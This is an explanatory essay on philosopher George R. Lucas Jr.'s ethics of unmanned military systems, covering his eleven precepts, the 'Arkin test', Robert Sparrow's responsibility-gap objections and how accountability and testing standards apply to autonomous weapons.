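# George R. Lucas Jr. on the ethics of unmanned systems in "Robots on the Battlefield" (2014)

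## What is the chapter, and how did it come to be written?

George R. Lucas Jr. is an American philosopher who taught military ethics at the US Naval Academy and the Naval Postgraduate School. He contributed a chapter on the ethical challenges of unmanned systems to *Robots on the Battlefield*, a collection published in January 2014 by the US Army's Combat Studies Institute Press and the French military academy at Saint-Cyr. An unmanned system is a vehicle or device with no person aboard, whether it is steered remotely or acts on its own programming. By 2014, armies had used such machines for years to keep watch and clear bombs, and air forces had used them to kill. In his work on the subject, Lucas asks what a machine must be able to do before a force may send it to war, and who is responsible for the harm if it goes wrong.

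This account was written without access to the chapter's text. Library catalogues describe the volume only as a whole, so the chapter's exact title, page numbers and order of argument remain unconfirmed. Lucas's views are taken from his law-journal article *Automated Warfare* and his other papers and talks. A search for the chapter may also turn up a text with a very similar name by Canning and Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, published in Vienna. Lucas had no part in that text, which begins with Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* The play introduced the word "robot" and raised what they call the first ethical question about robots, whether people were exploiting them.

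### The volume and where it came from

Ronan Doaré, Didier Danet, Jean-Paul Hanon and Gérard de Boisboissel edited *Robots on the Battlefield* (2014), a 260-page book subtitled "Contemporary Perspectives and Implications for the Future". Doaré directed the research centre of the Saint-Cyr schools at Coëtquidan in Brittany, where Boisboissel was a research engineer. An entry under Danet in a French research archive has "Contemporary Issues" in place of "Contemporary Perspectives", and some references date the book to 2013, but these are all references to the same work.

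In *Robots on the Battlefield*, the US Army's announcement of 13 January, Gott (2014) recommended the collection to commanders, planners and national policy makers, and said it included legal, ethical, technical and tactical articles. The French defence library's summary of the collection (Doaré et al.) also lists the organisation of army units and the effect of robots on civil liberties. So the book was intended for people who might have to order the use of these machines, and most of the other contributors were not philosophers.

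One such reader was Etienne Krier, a lieutenant colonel in the French army who was studying at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, home of the Combat Studies Institute Press. In his master's thesis, *French and US Army's Dilemma Between Athena and Ares*, finished that June, Krier (2014) asked whether fighting from a distance changes how soldiers see their enemies. He valued the Saint-Cyr collection because its articles took an army's point of view. His bibliography gives some idea of the book's layout. The book opens with strategy and history, in chapters by Antonin Tisseron on land forces and new technology, Mark Hagerott on robots and cyber war, and Christian Malis on whether robotics amounts to a revolution in military affairs. Eric Germain's chapter on international law starts at page 67, and General Benoît Royal's, on the ethical problems facing European leaders, at page 119. These five chapters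 are short for arguments of this kind, at six to sixteen pages each.

Much of the book grew out of earlier work in France. Saint-Cyr's research centre ran a programme on what it called the robotisation of the battlefield, and in June and December 2010 it held two meetings in Paris on the ethical and legal questions. Doaré and Hude (2011) published the proceedings as *Les Robots au coeur du champ de bataille*. According to the programme for the December meeting, *Robots militaires terrestres* (2010), a defence ministry lawyer introduced the open legal questions, and people from industry described the problems they expected as manufacturers. Specialists in the law of war spoke in the afternoon. One talk was on who would bear legal responsibility for the use of ground robots, and another was on how far a peacekeeping force could use them for surveillance without infringing individual freedom.

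A larger international meeting followed at Coëtquidan in November 2011, and Danet, Hanon and Boisboissel turned it into a book of more than 300 pages, *La guerre robotisée* (2012). For the American volume, Doaré and colleagues took some chapters from that book and others from a Czech collection, edited by Vaclav Krivanek and Alexandr Stefek, on the benefits and limits of robots for soldiers.

Several chapters can be linked to earlier work. Judging by its title, Germain's is an English version of the talk he gave in Paris in December 2010. Malis called his "New Extrapolations", and the earlier ones had appeared in *Robotique militaire* (2010), a special issue of the French defence magazine *Défense et sécurité internationale*. Tisseron's title matches that of a study he wrote for the French army in 2012.

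No earlier version of Lucas's chapter can be identified, and it is unclear whether he wrote it for the volume or adapted an older piece. A talk at Saint-Cyr would be a plausible origin, since he taught there at some point. But he was not among the speakers in December 2010, and the catalogue entry for the 2011 proceedings names the editors but not the contributors. A translation from French seems unlikely, since Lucas is an American who publishes in English.

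### Lucas's career

Lucas graduated in physics from the College of William and Mary and won a research award in 1971 for work in particle physics, then took a doctorate in philosophy at Northwestern University in 1978, according to Penn Law's short biography, *George R. Lucas, Jr* (2019). He went on to hold a chair in ethics at the Naval Academy, which trains future officers of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and a professorship of ethics and public policy at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, where serving officers study for advanced degrees. He later taught at the Naval War College. Neither that biography nor his Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) profile, *George Lucas*, gives a date for his teaching at Saint-Cyr.

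Of Lucas's posts, the one in Monterey bears most directly on unmanned systems. Around 2011 the Secretary of the Navy was sponsoring a new consortium at the school, CRUSER, to organise its research and teaching on robotics and unmanned vehicles. Lucas was one of two advisers on Larkin (2011), a Navy lieutenant's master's thesis on these vehicles that mentions the consortium in its abstract. He was therefore writing about the ethics of the machines at an institution that was also working on how to build and use them. That gave him a closer view of the engineering than most philosophers had, but it also meant his employer had a stake in the technology, which readers may want to keep in mind when he argues against banning it.

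### The military and legal terms

People use "drone" and "robot" for machines that differ in who decides what the machine does next, which is the difference that matters most here. In a remotely piloted system, a person decides. A Reaper's crew may sit in Nevada while the aircraft circles over Afghanistan, but one of them still has to look at the screen, choose the target and release the missile.

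An autonomous system carries out its task without further human input once someone has started it. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships, is an old example. The crew switches it to automatic, and it then detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself, because no sailor could react in time. Many other machines are only partly autonomous, such as an aircraft that flies a route and lands on its own but needs a person's order before it fires.

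Philosophers also use "autonomy" for the capacity to form intentions, judge right and wrong and be held responsible. Lucas calls this moral autonomy and denies that machines have it. A Phalanx has a good deal of operational autonomy, which has nothing to do with free will, but no moral autonomy. A reader who confuses the two will misread most of what Lucas says.

The law of armed conflict is the body of international rules on conduct in war, drawn from treaties such as the Geneva Conventions and from long-standing custom. It binds both sides, whoever started the war. For example, soldiers may not shoot an enemy who has surrendered. Colonel Marc de Fritsch, a French officer whom Krier interviewed, called it the "miracle of war" when a man raises his hands and the person about to kill him stops. De Fritsch thought that any empathy behind this came from closeness, since the attacker is enduring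 the same fight and can see the man in front of him. French officers were troubled, among other things, by whether such restraint would survive when the attacker is far away or is a robot.

Two rules within this law come up constantly in the debate over unmanned systems. One is distinction, which requires a force to direct its attacks at fighters and military objects and never at civilians. A soldier may fire at an enemy rifleman but not at the farmer in the next field. The rule is harder to apply if the farmer is carrying a rifle to protect his sheep, because the soldier then has to consider the farmer's behaviour and the circumstances as well as the weapon. A camera with good software may detect the rifle faster than any soldier could but still misclassify the farmer as a fighter.

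Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker should expect harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander may bomb an ammunition depot even if a night watchman will probably die, but may not bring down a full apartment block to kill one sniper on the roof. The law doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies, so somebody has to judge each case. A programmer who wanted a machine to apply the rule would have to find a way to write that judgement down.

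Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when and how its members may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. For example, the law lets troops attack an enemy fighter who is asleep, but their rules of engagement may tell them to hold fire unless someone is threatening them, perhaps because the commander is trying to win over the village. Such orders can change from one week or one district to the next. General Royal told Krier that France had no objection to armed drones or battle robots on a legitimate battlefield, provided that they came under planned rules of engagement just as aircraft, artillery and helicopters do. He did object to the American policy of targeted killing.

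### Unmanned systems in use, and the dispute over autonomy

US forces had no robots on the ground when they invaded Iraq in 2003, but the machines arrived quickly. In the Brookings Institution's *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, Peter W. Singer, a specialist in military technology, gave figures of 150 at the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later, and about 12,000 by the end of 2008, in nearly two dozen varieties. Most of their work was unglamorous. In *Automated Warfare*, Lucas mentions unarmed ground robots for exploring caves, disposing of bombs and recovering the wounded. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, a paper on risk and ethics, likewise said that a robot could spare a soldier's life when dealing with roadside bombs or mountain caves. Tisseron (2012) judged that the United States and Israel were ahead, and that the whole process was still in its early days.

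Nearly all of these machines had a person in charge of them. Contratto, a US Air Force colonel writing at the Air War College, noted that the robots then in the field still operated with humans "in the loop", meaning that a person took part in each decision. The argument was about future machines. The prototypes that Singer described were already more autonomous than the robots in service, and armed forces had practical reasons to want still more autonomy. An enemy can jam a radio link, and a force that needs a trained operator for every machine soon runs out of operators.

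Critics were warning about autonomous weapons before the United States had any ground robots in Iraq. E-International Relations' *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots* recounts that the physicists Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud called for a ban on autonomous "killer robots" in a 2002 paper. The philosopher Robert Sparrow and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey followed in 2007, and the philosopher Peter Asaro joined them in 2008. They rejected the claim that such weapons could adequately follow the laws of war, and feared losing the empathy and mercy that soldiers sometimes show. Their objections later contributed to an organised campaign for a ban.

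Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took the other side. He was working on ways to build the laws of war into a robot's software. The Heritage Foundation's *Autonomous Military Technology* quotes his view that careful use of such robots could reduce deaths among non-combatants, although he did not expect them to behave perfectly. The Christian Science Monitor's *The pros and cons of a robot army*, a 2010 news report, raised the question of whether a robot must tell soldiers from civilians without ever making a mistake or need only decide well more often than human soldiers do. Lucas's answer, which he named the Arkin test, is close to the second.

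## Must a robot be moral to be used in war?

Lucas thinks a robot need not be moral to be used in war. In September 2013, a few months before *Robots on the Battlefield* came out, he gave a talk at Santa Clara University on whether a machine can have a conscience. His answer was a definite "no", according to *Can a machine have a conscience?*, a summary by the Markkula Center, which hosted the talk. He thought it better to ask whether engineers could design a robot to comply with the laws of war and the demands of morality, and his answer to that question was "maybe". He comes across as more confident in Viodi's *Robot Morality* (2013), another report of the talk.

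Lucas gave his reasons for answering no in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013), a law-review article from about the same time. What philosophers call folk psychology explains people's conduct by their beliefs, intentions and desires. Lucas holds that machines have none of these, so a machine can't commit a war crime or be held to account. On his view, an autonomous robot can no more commit a crime than a shell that lands on a school can, though the gunner who fired the shell may have committed one.

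Lucas did not think a robot had to be moral to be used in war. "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical", he wrote. He thought a force needed safe, reliable machines whose programming conformed to the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Engineers can specify those requirements and test for them, which they can't do with a conscience. Lucas thought computer models of moral reasoning were possible but formidably hard. He advised his audience to set them aside for now and build something simple that engineers already knew how to build.

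Viodi reports that Lucas also told the audience that a robot that can detect an AK-47 should behave like the least experienced member of the forces, a newly recruited private who follows the rules of engagement. Armies train new recruits, give them orders and tell them whom to ask when the orders don't cover a situation, rather than relying on them for moral insight.

### The submarine and the sanctuary

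In *Automated Warfare*, Lucas imagines the US Navy sending a single crewed vessel to the waters around the Senkaku islands, which Japan and China both claim. During the Cold War, rival submarines shadowed each other in contested waters, at a risk and expense that navies can no longer routinely bear. Lucas's vessel instead releases several underwater vehicles, each programmed to search, find and report, and then to carry on or return. One vehicle comes across a foreign submarine surveying the seabed for minerals and follows it. The submarine flees into a marine sanctuary, administered by a third country, perhaps the Philippines, where the vehicle is not allowed.

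A human captain in the same place would have to choose between the mission and the boundary. The navy's standing orders require captains to contact headquarters for clearance or discontinue the mission, rather than settle the matter by moral reflection. Lucas calls a mission like this "highly scripted" and points out that a programmer can fairly easily write the same instruction for the vehicle, which then respects the sanctuary without understanding why sanctuaries matter.

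The example suits Lucas's argument in several ways. The boundary is a line on a chart, so the vehicle only has to compare its position with a set of coordinates. Somebody has foreseen the situation and written an order for it. Because the mission is surveillance, turning back too soon would make the navy lose track of a submarine but would not kill anyone.

Lucas later addressed the problem of contacting headquarters in a paper with Robert Sparrow, one of his main opponents on autonomous weapons. *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas, 2016) observed that communication through water is difficult and that a submerged vehicle risks revealing its position whenever it transmits. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) had a deeper worry about any robot that refers hard cases to a person. The robot must first recognise that a case is hard, which may take as much judgement as resolving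 it. Neither objection applies to the sanctuary example, because the vehicle can turn back without sending a signal and its position on the chart triggers the rule. An armed vehicle would have no charted boundary to check when trying to establish whether a fishing boat was laying mines.

Targets are also easier to tell apart at sea than on land. Sparrow and Lucas note that there is almost no civilian traffic under water, and that the few civilian submarines comparable to military ones mostly keep to oil rigs and undersea cables. Sonar and radar separate warships from civilian vessels better than cameras and lasers separate targets on land. They expect that if robots ever become capable of distinction, it will happen at sea.

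Even there, they list four cases that an armed robot would struggle to handle: a warship may belong to a neutral country, a crew may surrender by signal lights or flags, a ship may be too badly damaged to fight or signal, and a merchant ship may or may not be carrying enemy troops. Seafarers also have a duty to rescue people lost in the water, including enemies, so designers would have to decide whether a large armed vessel with no crew should carry life rafts or emergency beacons. Someone has to think of all this before the vehicle sails, and each addition makes the script longer and less certain.

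The difficulties are greater on land. Sparrow notes that a robot doing a Reaper's job in Afghanistan would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and find any children nearby. A man with a rifle may also be a civilian, such as a farmer guarding his sheep. Sensors may be unable to distinguish a soldier lying in ambush from one who is unconscious and badly wounded, and therefore protected by law. People often make these distinctions using context and what they expect others to do. Sparrow doubts that a computer could do so without human-level general intelligence.

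Lucas didn't dispute this in his talk. He said that philosophers love borderline cases, but engineers start with what is easy. He concluded that armed forces would not use robots for ground fighting like that in Afghanistan, because robots could not handle it. The conclusion doesn't follow, because an army under enough pressure may well field a machine that isn't ready. Lucas therefore needs a rule as well as a prediction, and he did offer one.

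### The Arkin test

Lucas called this rule the modified Arkin test and listed it fifth among eleven precepts that he offered as an emerging consensus on autonomous systems. A force may lawfully use a machine alongside people or in their place if someone can show that it complies with the relevant laws and rules of engagement "as (or even more) reliably and consistently as human agents under similar circumstances". The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to use the machine. Because the comparison depends on similar circumstances, passing the test in the open ocean doesn't show how a vehicle would perform in a crowded harbour.

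Lucas compared this to the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should count as intelligent if people conversing with it in writing can't tell it from a person. Lucas wrote that a robot likewise satisfies the demand when its behaviour in a given context is indistinguishable from a human's, or better. Both tests are based only on behaviour, not on what goes on inside the machine. But unlike Turing's test, Lucas's doesn't require the machine to pass for a human. A robot that broke the law far less often than any soldier would pass, even though it would be easy to tell from a soldier.

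The four precepts before the test are its premises. Under Precept 1, a change in technology, such as replacing a pilot with software, doesn't in itself make a lawful and justified mission wrong, unless the new weapon is already illegal or evil in itself. Lucas reasoned the same way about targeted killing when Viodi's reporter asked him about drone strikes. The policy troubled him, but special forces and snipers also carried it out, so he thought people should examine the policy rather than the aircraft.

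Under Precept 2, a force owes its own members every possible reduction of risk in a justified mission. Under Precept 3, it does not owe the enemy a fair fight. *Applying AI on the Battlefield* sets out one opposing argument, that the honour of the military profession depends on combatants sharing the risk equally. Lucas thought people who argued this confused war with jousting. Under Precept 4, a force must use whichever available means is expected to comply most closely with the law and the rules of engagement.

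Lucas's boldest claim, which he derived from Precepts 2 and 4, was that using a machine is "morally required" if it can be expected both to reduce the risk to a force's own people and to comply with the law better than soldiers do. If it only equals soldiers in compliance, a commander may use it but doesn't have to. Lucas didn't say what should happen when the two precepts conflict. Suppose a robot would spare more civilians than an infantry squad, but technicians would have to stay close to it under fire. Precept 4 would favour the robot, but Precept 2 might favour the squad.

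Lucas is also not fully consistent about what the test is supposed to prove. In a footnote he says that calling it a test of "morality" is somewhat misleading, because it concerns compliance with international law and not moral judgement. Yet according to Precept 5, a machine that passes satisfies the requirements of law "and morality". Sparrow's main objection concerns this claim about morality.

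### Would machines do better than soldiers?

Arkin begins his case for military robots, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, with common explanations for war crimes, among them revenge for heavy losses, weak leadership, unclear orders and pleasure in the power to kill. A robot, he argues, would be free of anger and fear. It would not have to protect itself, so its designers could make it hold fire when the target was uncertain, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. It could carry better sensors and combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. Soldiers might also behave better if a robot in their unit could record what they did.

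Arkin's most concrete example is the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He attributes such disasters partly to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe and disregard the rest. He thinks engineers can build robots without this weakness.

Arkin acknowledged that his laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily". He wanted robots to work beside soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, where they would not need the full range of human moral abilities. This is close to Lucas's scripted mission. Arkin also anticipated Lucas's claim about obligation, since he thought there might be a moral imperative to use robots that spared more civilians.

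Sharkey replied to Arkin in the same 2010 issue of the *Journal of Military Ethics* with "Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting". Sparrow and Lucas cite him for the objection that identifying a combatant, especially in a counterinsurgency, takes complex judgements about context that machines probably won't be able to make for the foreseeable future. Lucas can accept this forecast about technology, because if Sharkey is right, the machines will fail the Arkin test and Lucas's rule will keep them out of that kind of war.

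Sharkey's other worry, about losing the empathy and mercy that soldiers sometimes show, is harder for Lucas to answer, because a robot that lacks anger also lacks pity. *Applying AI on the Battlefield* includes the argument that emotions improve moral judgement and are indispensable to it. The Arkin test counts breaches of the law and the rules of engagement, so it leaves out cases where a soldier could lawfully shoot but doesn't. A machine could pass with a perfect record and still kill people whom a soldier would have spared. Lucas could answer that commanders can write stricter rules of engagement, but those would cover only the kinds of mercy that somebody had thought of in advance.

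Sparrow objects to using human soldiers' conduct as the benchmark. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters is not excused because other soldiers typically kill three. Morality requires people not to kill civilians deliberately or carelessly at all, and Sparrow thinks that doing better than a bad average satisfies only someone who cares only about the number of deaths.

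Lucas's Precept 4 suggests a reply. A commander who must attack and has two units available ought to send the one that makes fewer mistakes, and nobody would call that choice a licence to kill civilians. The same should hold if the better unit is a machine. This reply works for a commander who has to send somebody, but it does much less to justify a mission that nobody would have ordered without the robot.

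### Respect for the people targeted

Sparrow then concedes more than most critics do. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that robots attacking tanks, aircraft or warships in a limited area might distinguish military targets from civilian ones very reliably, perhaps better than people. He still thinks something is wrong, and he looks for the problem in the reasons behind the rule of distinction.

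Sparrow starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that even in war people must treat one another as persons. A soldier who considers whether someone is a fighter or a civilian acknowledges that this person might have a right not to be attacked. Killing can be compatible with that acknowledgement, which on Nagel's account separates lawful war from slaughter. Sparrow argues that when a robot selects the target, no human being has considered the person or decided that they should die, although the death may be lawful and a soldier might have chosen the same target.

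Lucas's best answer comes from his own premise that robots have no intentions. If that is right, a robot doesn't kill anyone in the sense that matters here. The people who send it do the killing, as they do when they fire a long-range missile at a building without knowing who is inside, and the relationship that Nagel cares about is between them and their enemies. Sparrow anticipates this answer and concedes a good deal to it. He says his argument is at its strongest only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is merely a tool, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention, on what people take such an act to express. He thinks this conventional version is still strong enough to support a prohibition, though he doesn't use a survey or experiment to compare the two sides' intuitions.

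The reply is convincing for a torpedo sent after a particular submarine. It is less convincing when the people in charge know less about what the machine will attack. An officer who releases a robot over a wide area for a month, with only a general description of its targets, has made a decision about a category of people but hardly about any individual in it. Lucas does require human oversight of decisions to attack, which would solve much of this problem but sacrifice some of the speed and secrecy that make autonomy attractive to armed forces.

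### US rules, and machines that learn

Lucas reassured his audience in 2013 that lethal autonomous robots did not yet exist and that the Defense Department did not allow them. The second claim, which the Markkula Center summarized as robots being "either autonomous or lethal, but not both", overstates the rule. The department's Directive 3000.09, of November 2012, required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It let forces use supervised autonomous weapons, such as the Phalanx, to defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attack, provided that the weapons did not select people as targets. Most other lethal autonomous weapons were allowed if senior officials approved them before development and again before fielding.

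In practice the approval process was demanding, and Arkin called the directive "tantamount to a quasi-moratorium". But the services were already planning beyond it. Majumdar (2014), in *The Legal and Moral Problems of Autonomous Strike Aircraft*, reported that the Navy's proposed carrier-based strike drone would be autonomous with a "man-on-the-loop", someone who supervises the machine and can step in. When the department revised the directive in January 2023, it kept the approval process and again did not impose a ban.

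A programmer wrote down what the Phalanx and the sanctuary vehicle do, which may not be true of newer weapons. Sparrow reserves the word "autonomous" for systems complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why. His clearest case is a weapon whose behaviour comes largely from machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples. Lucas shared some of this unease. He said in his talk that he did not want to give his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, a pistol, and warned that strong artificial intelligence was likely to be unpredictable.

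A robot can use machine learning for some tasks and fixed rules for others. Drone makers in Ukraine have fitted attack drones with trained image-recognition software that can keep a drone on its target after jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot still chooses the target, and the software does a narrow job within a fairly simple script. The sanctuary vehicle could likewise use a trained classifier to recognise submarines by their sound and still follow a fixed rule about the boundary. Lucas's argument applies reasonably well to such hybrids.

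It fits much less well when the learned part also chooses the target or decides when to stop. The Arkin test does not rule out such a weapon, because it concerns performance, not how engineers achieved it. But the sanctuary example was persuasive because a reader could follow the instruction and see what the vehicle would do at the boundary. With a learned rule there may be no instruction to read, and a good record in trials is weaker evidence about situations the trials left out.

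## Who answers for harm, and what standard must designers meet?

A machine that passes the Arkin test will still sometimes attack the wrong target, because it only has to do as well as people, who also make mistakes. Lucas therefore uses the last six of his eleven precepts to set out who answers for the harm, along with what he expects of the people who design and build unmanned systems.

Under Precept 6, a force may not leave the decision to attack solely to an unmanned system "in the absence of human oversight". The people in the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, also remain accountable for the attack. Lucas credits this rule, his main limit on these machines, to Asaro, one of his opponents. Asaro co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants to outlaw autonomous weapons.

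Precept 7, on due care, requires designers and manufacturers to comply with Precepts 1 to 5 and test their systems rigorously. If they do so in good faith, Lucas considers their work lawful and morally justified. Under Precept 10, testers must first quantify how well people perform in the conditions where the machine will work, and the machine must then do at least as well. Under Precept 11, everyone who develops, buys or uses unmanned systems for military purposes must attend a seminar of at least eight hours on the precepts, then sign a copy and file it with the authorities before continuing their work. Procurement officials must also attend, and must write the benchmarks into contracts.

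Lucas was also working on safeguards inside the vehicle. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* lists a paper on "run-time ethics checking" that he wrote with Duane Davis and Robert McGhee in August 2013. Such checks run while a vehicle is operating, so they might catch a forbidden action that earlier trials missed.

When a machine fails despite due care, Precept 8 applies product liability law, under which a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product without having been careless. Precept 9 covers people who develop or build systems in wilful disregard of the precepts, or in culpable ignorance, meaning they should have known better. This includes people who skip safety tests or falsify the results. Lucas would have offenders tried for war crimes at the International Criminal Court, or for reckless endangerment or criminal negligence in a domestic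 court. He accepts the death penalty where a country has it.

These penalties are harsh for what Lucas presents as soft law, meaning agreed principles that are not binding. Precepts 8 and 9 therefore work only if existing law already provides for the compensation and the prosecutions. Lucas returned to these offences in *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies* (2023), where he treats avoiding reckless endangerment and criminal negligence as a professional duty of engineers and members of the armed forces.

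### One mistaken attack, three causes

An invented case shows how the precepts divide the blame. A navy posts an armed, uncrewed boat to guard an anchorage. The boat misidentifies a fishing vessel as an attacker and sinks it, killing four people. An officer supervising from shore could have stopped the attack but had only a few seconds to do so.

Suppose the cause was a random failure of a radar component, of a kind that engineers knew would happen occasionally and that no reasonable amount of testing would have prevented. The manufacturer owes the families compensation under Precept 8, but nobody has committed a crime. The officer remains accountable under Precept 6, but Lucas doesn't explain what that means for someone who had no warning and made no mistake. It might only mean giving evidence to an inquiry.

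Now suppose the software had mistaken fishing vessels for attackers in the manufacturer's own trials, and a manager had deleted those results. The manager and anyone who knowingly helped would face prosecution under Precept 9. The officer and the navy's commanders would not if they had relied on the test report in good faith, though they would have had some reason to check it. In the interview *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, Sparrow warns that there is often an "enormous gap" between what arms manufacturers promise and what they deliver, especially with robots.

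Finally, suppose the manufacturer tested the boat honestly, but only in open water, and told the navy so. A commander short of patrol boats sent it into a crowded harbour anyway. The commander is to blame, but not under Precept 9, which covers only research, design and manufacture. Lucas probably didn't mean to exempt commanders, since he says elsewhere in the article that existing law covers reckless use. They would answer under Precept 6 and through the ordinary law of war and military discipline.

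Under Precept 11, anyone who fails to attend the seminar and file the form becomes criminally liable for "any phase of their work", including accidents. In the first version of the story, a careful engineer who had missed the seminar could therefore be prosecuted over the failed radar component, even though missing the seminar had nothing to do with the deaths.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for deaths caused by some future weapons. He begins from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He then supposes that a robot could become autonomous enough to make its own decision to kill. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, a 2011 article that Lucas co-wrote with Marchant, Allenby and others, lists the programmer, the commanding officer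 and the machine itself as the candidates Sparrow considers for responsibility.

Sparrow finds a problem with blaming the programmer, the commander or the robot. The programmer didn't choose the target, and may have warned the buyers that the robot would sometimes act unpredictably. The commander didn't order this attack and may have had no way to foresee or prevent it. Commanders do answer for their troops, but if a soldier disobeys orders and the commander took every feasible step to prevent it, the soldier is to blame instead. A robot can't take the blame as a soldier can, because remorse and punishment don't seem to apply to a machine. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong, because nobody could be held responsible for the harm.

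His closest comparison is with child soldiers. A child may really decide to shoot someone and still be too young to bear the moral responsibility. An officer ordered to send children into battle can't fairly be held responsible for what they do there. Even the person who conscripted them seems responsible for the conscription rather than for each killing.

Sparrow's argument in "Killer Robots" covers fewer weapons than the title suggests. In the interview, he says that when a remotely controlled aircraft kills someone, the person operating it is responsible. He compares a robot that reacts automatically, however sophisticated its computer, to a landmine, and says the people who laid the mine, ordered it or designed it are responsible. Only a robot that really made its own decisions would leave a gap in responsibility, and he thought no military robot of the time was close to doing so.

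Sparrow had therefore already granted much of Lucas's reply. If machines have no beliefs or intentions, as Lucas holds, then every robot is a kind of landmine, and we can look for a responsible person as usual. Lucas also became more dismissive of the objection over time. The 2011 article took no side on Sparrow's argument and called for further investigation. Two years later, in a footnote, Lucas called the objection that machines can't be held accountable "largely discredited".

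Lucas's main reason was that a "regulatory and criminal regime" already exists for people and organisations that are reckless or criminally negligent in designing, making or using unmanned systems. For support he cited the 2011 article, which describes the guidelines and policies on military robots as a "patchwork". The International Criminal Court could do little about culpable ignorance, because it generally convicts only people who acted with intent and knowledge.

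Still, Lucas's reply is reasonable for the falsified tests and the crowded harbour, where somebody plainly did wrong. It is less useful when harm occurs even though everyone was careful, which can happen without the robot having a will of its own. McDermid, Morgan and Porter, who work in engineering, law and philosophy at the University of York, define a responsibility gap as a situation where the normal conditions for holding people morally responsible for harm are absent, whether or not the machine has a mind. They also describe a "semantic gap", where developers lack the normal conditions for specifying completely what a system should do. Weapons that learn their own rules are an obvious example.

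Lucas could reply that whoever chose to field a weapon that nobody fully understood should answer for that choice. This is convincing if the navy had barely tested the weapon, but much less so if years of honest trials had given everyone good reason to trust it. Sparrow expected armed forces to deal with such cases by making commanders strictly liable, meaning responsible for every resulting death whether or not they could have prevented it. He worried that this would be unfair to commanders, but he would insist on it if forces used weapons with something close to genuine artificial intelligence, because he thought it would be worse if nobody were held responsible.

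### When nobody was at fault

McDermid and colleagues distinguish the responsibility gap from a liability gap, where the normal conditions for compensating victims are missing. Precept 8 addresses only the liability gap. After the radar failure, the families would receive money without having to prove that anyone was careless, but they would still have nobody to blame.

In war they might not receive the money either. Relatives of some of the passengers on the airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a US appeals court dismissed their claims against both because the deaths arose from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but under a settlement with Iran and without admitting legal liability. Existing law did not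 give these families what Precept 8 promises. The precept may work better for the border patrols and police operations that *Automated Warfare* also covers, since victims at home have a better chance of having their claims heard in court.

Even families who are paid in full will want to know what happened and whether it could happen again. Lucas calls for "financial and other compensation", which could include an explanation and an apology, though he doesn't develop the idea. He says more in Precept 9, where he singles out the failure to test properly after a malfunction. The manufacturer may be blameless the first time the radar fails, but if it keeps selling the boats without looking for the cause, it is no longer blameless the next time.

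Precept 8 concerns errors that people could reasonably expect to happen now and then. A navy that buys hundreds of these boats knows that some will probably misfire, so whoever approved the purchase accepted that risk on other people's behalf and ought to be able to defend the decision. If they can, compensation and an honest inquiry seem enough. We don't usually ask for more when a well-made artillery shell goes astray, and there seems to be little reason to treat a robot differently.

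### What a benchmark can prove

Precept 10 is the most practical of Lucas's rules for designers, and a calculation with invented figures shows how demanding it is. Suppose human crews attack the wrong target in 2% of comparable engagements, and testers want to be 95% confident that the armed boat errs less often. If the boat's true error rate were also 2%, it would get through one trial without a mistake with probability 0.98, and through *n* independent trials with probability 0.98ⁿ. The testers need enough trials to bring that figure down to 5%:

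0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The boat must therefore complete 149 trials without a mistake. If the testers allow for one mistake, they need 236.

A good machine can easily fail this test. A boat that errs in 1% of engagements, half as often as the crews, has only about a 22% chance of completing 149 trials without a mistake. Better human crews also make the test longer. If they erred once in 1,000 engagements, the boat would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The human error rate is also an estimate, and armed forces may not have good records of how often their crews misjudge a target, especially when nobody survives to dispute the report.

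The result holds only for the conditions the testers tried, and running the same simulated approach 149 times provides evidence closer to that of one trial than of 149 separate ones. Testers may also miss some situations. Sparrow gives the example of an enemy tank, normally a lawful target, that has started towing a bus full of schoolchildren.

Surrender is a less far-fetched case. Marchant and colleagues recount that during the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers raised makeshift white flags to an unarmed American drone that was checking the damage from a battleship's guns. The people operating the drone could see the flags. Trials of an armed robot would have to include people trying to surrender to it in whatever way occurred to them.

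Someone other than the manufacturer also has to check the results. In May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its staff by about half. That office oversees realistic trials of major weapons before the services deploy them in large numbers, so the cut makes Lucas's benchmarks harder to enforce.

### The awkward place of human oversight

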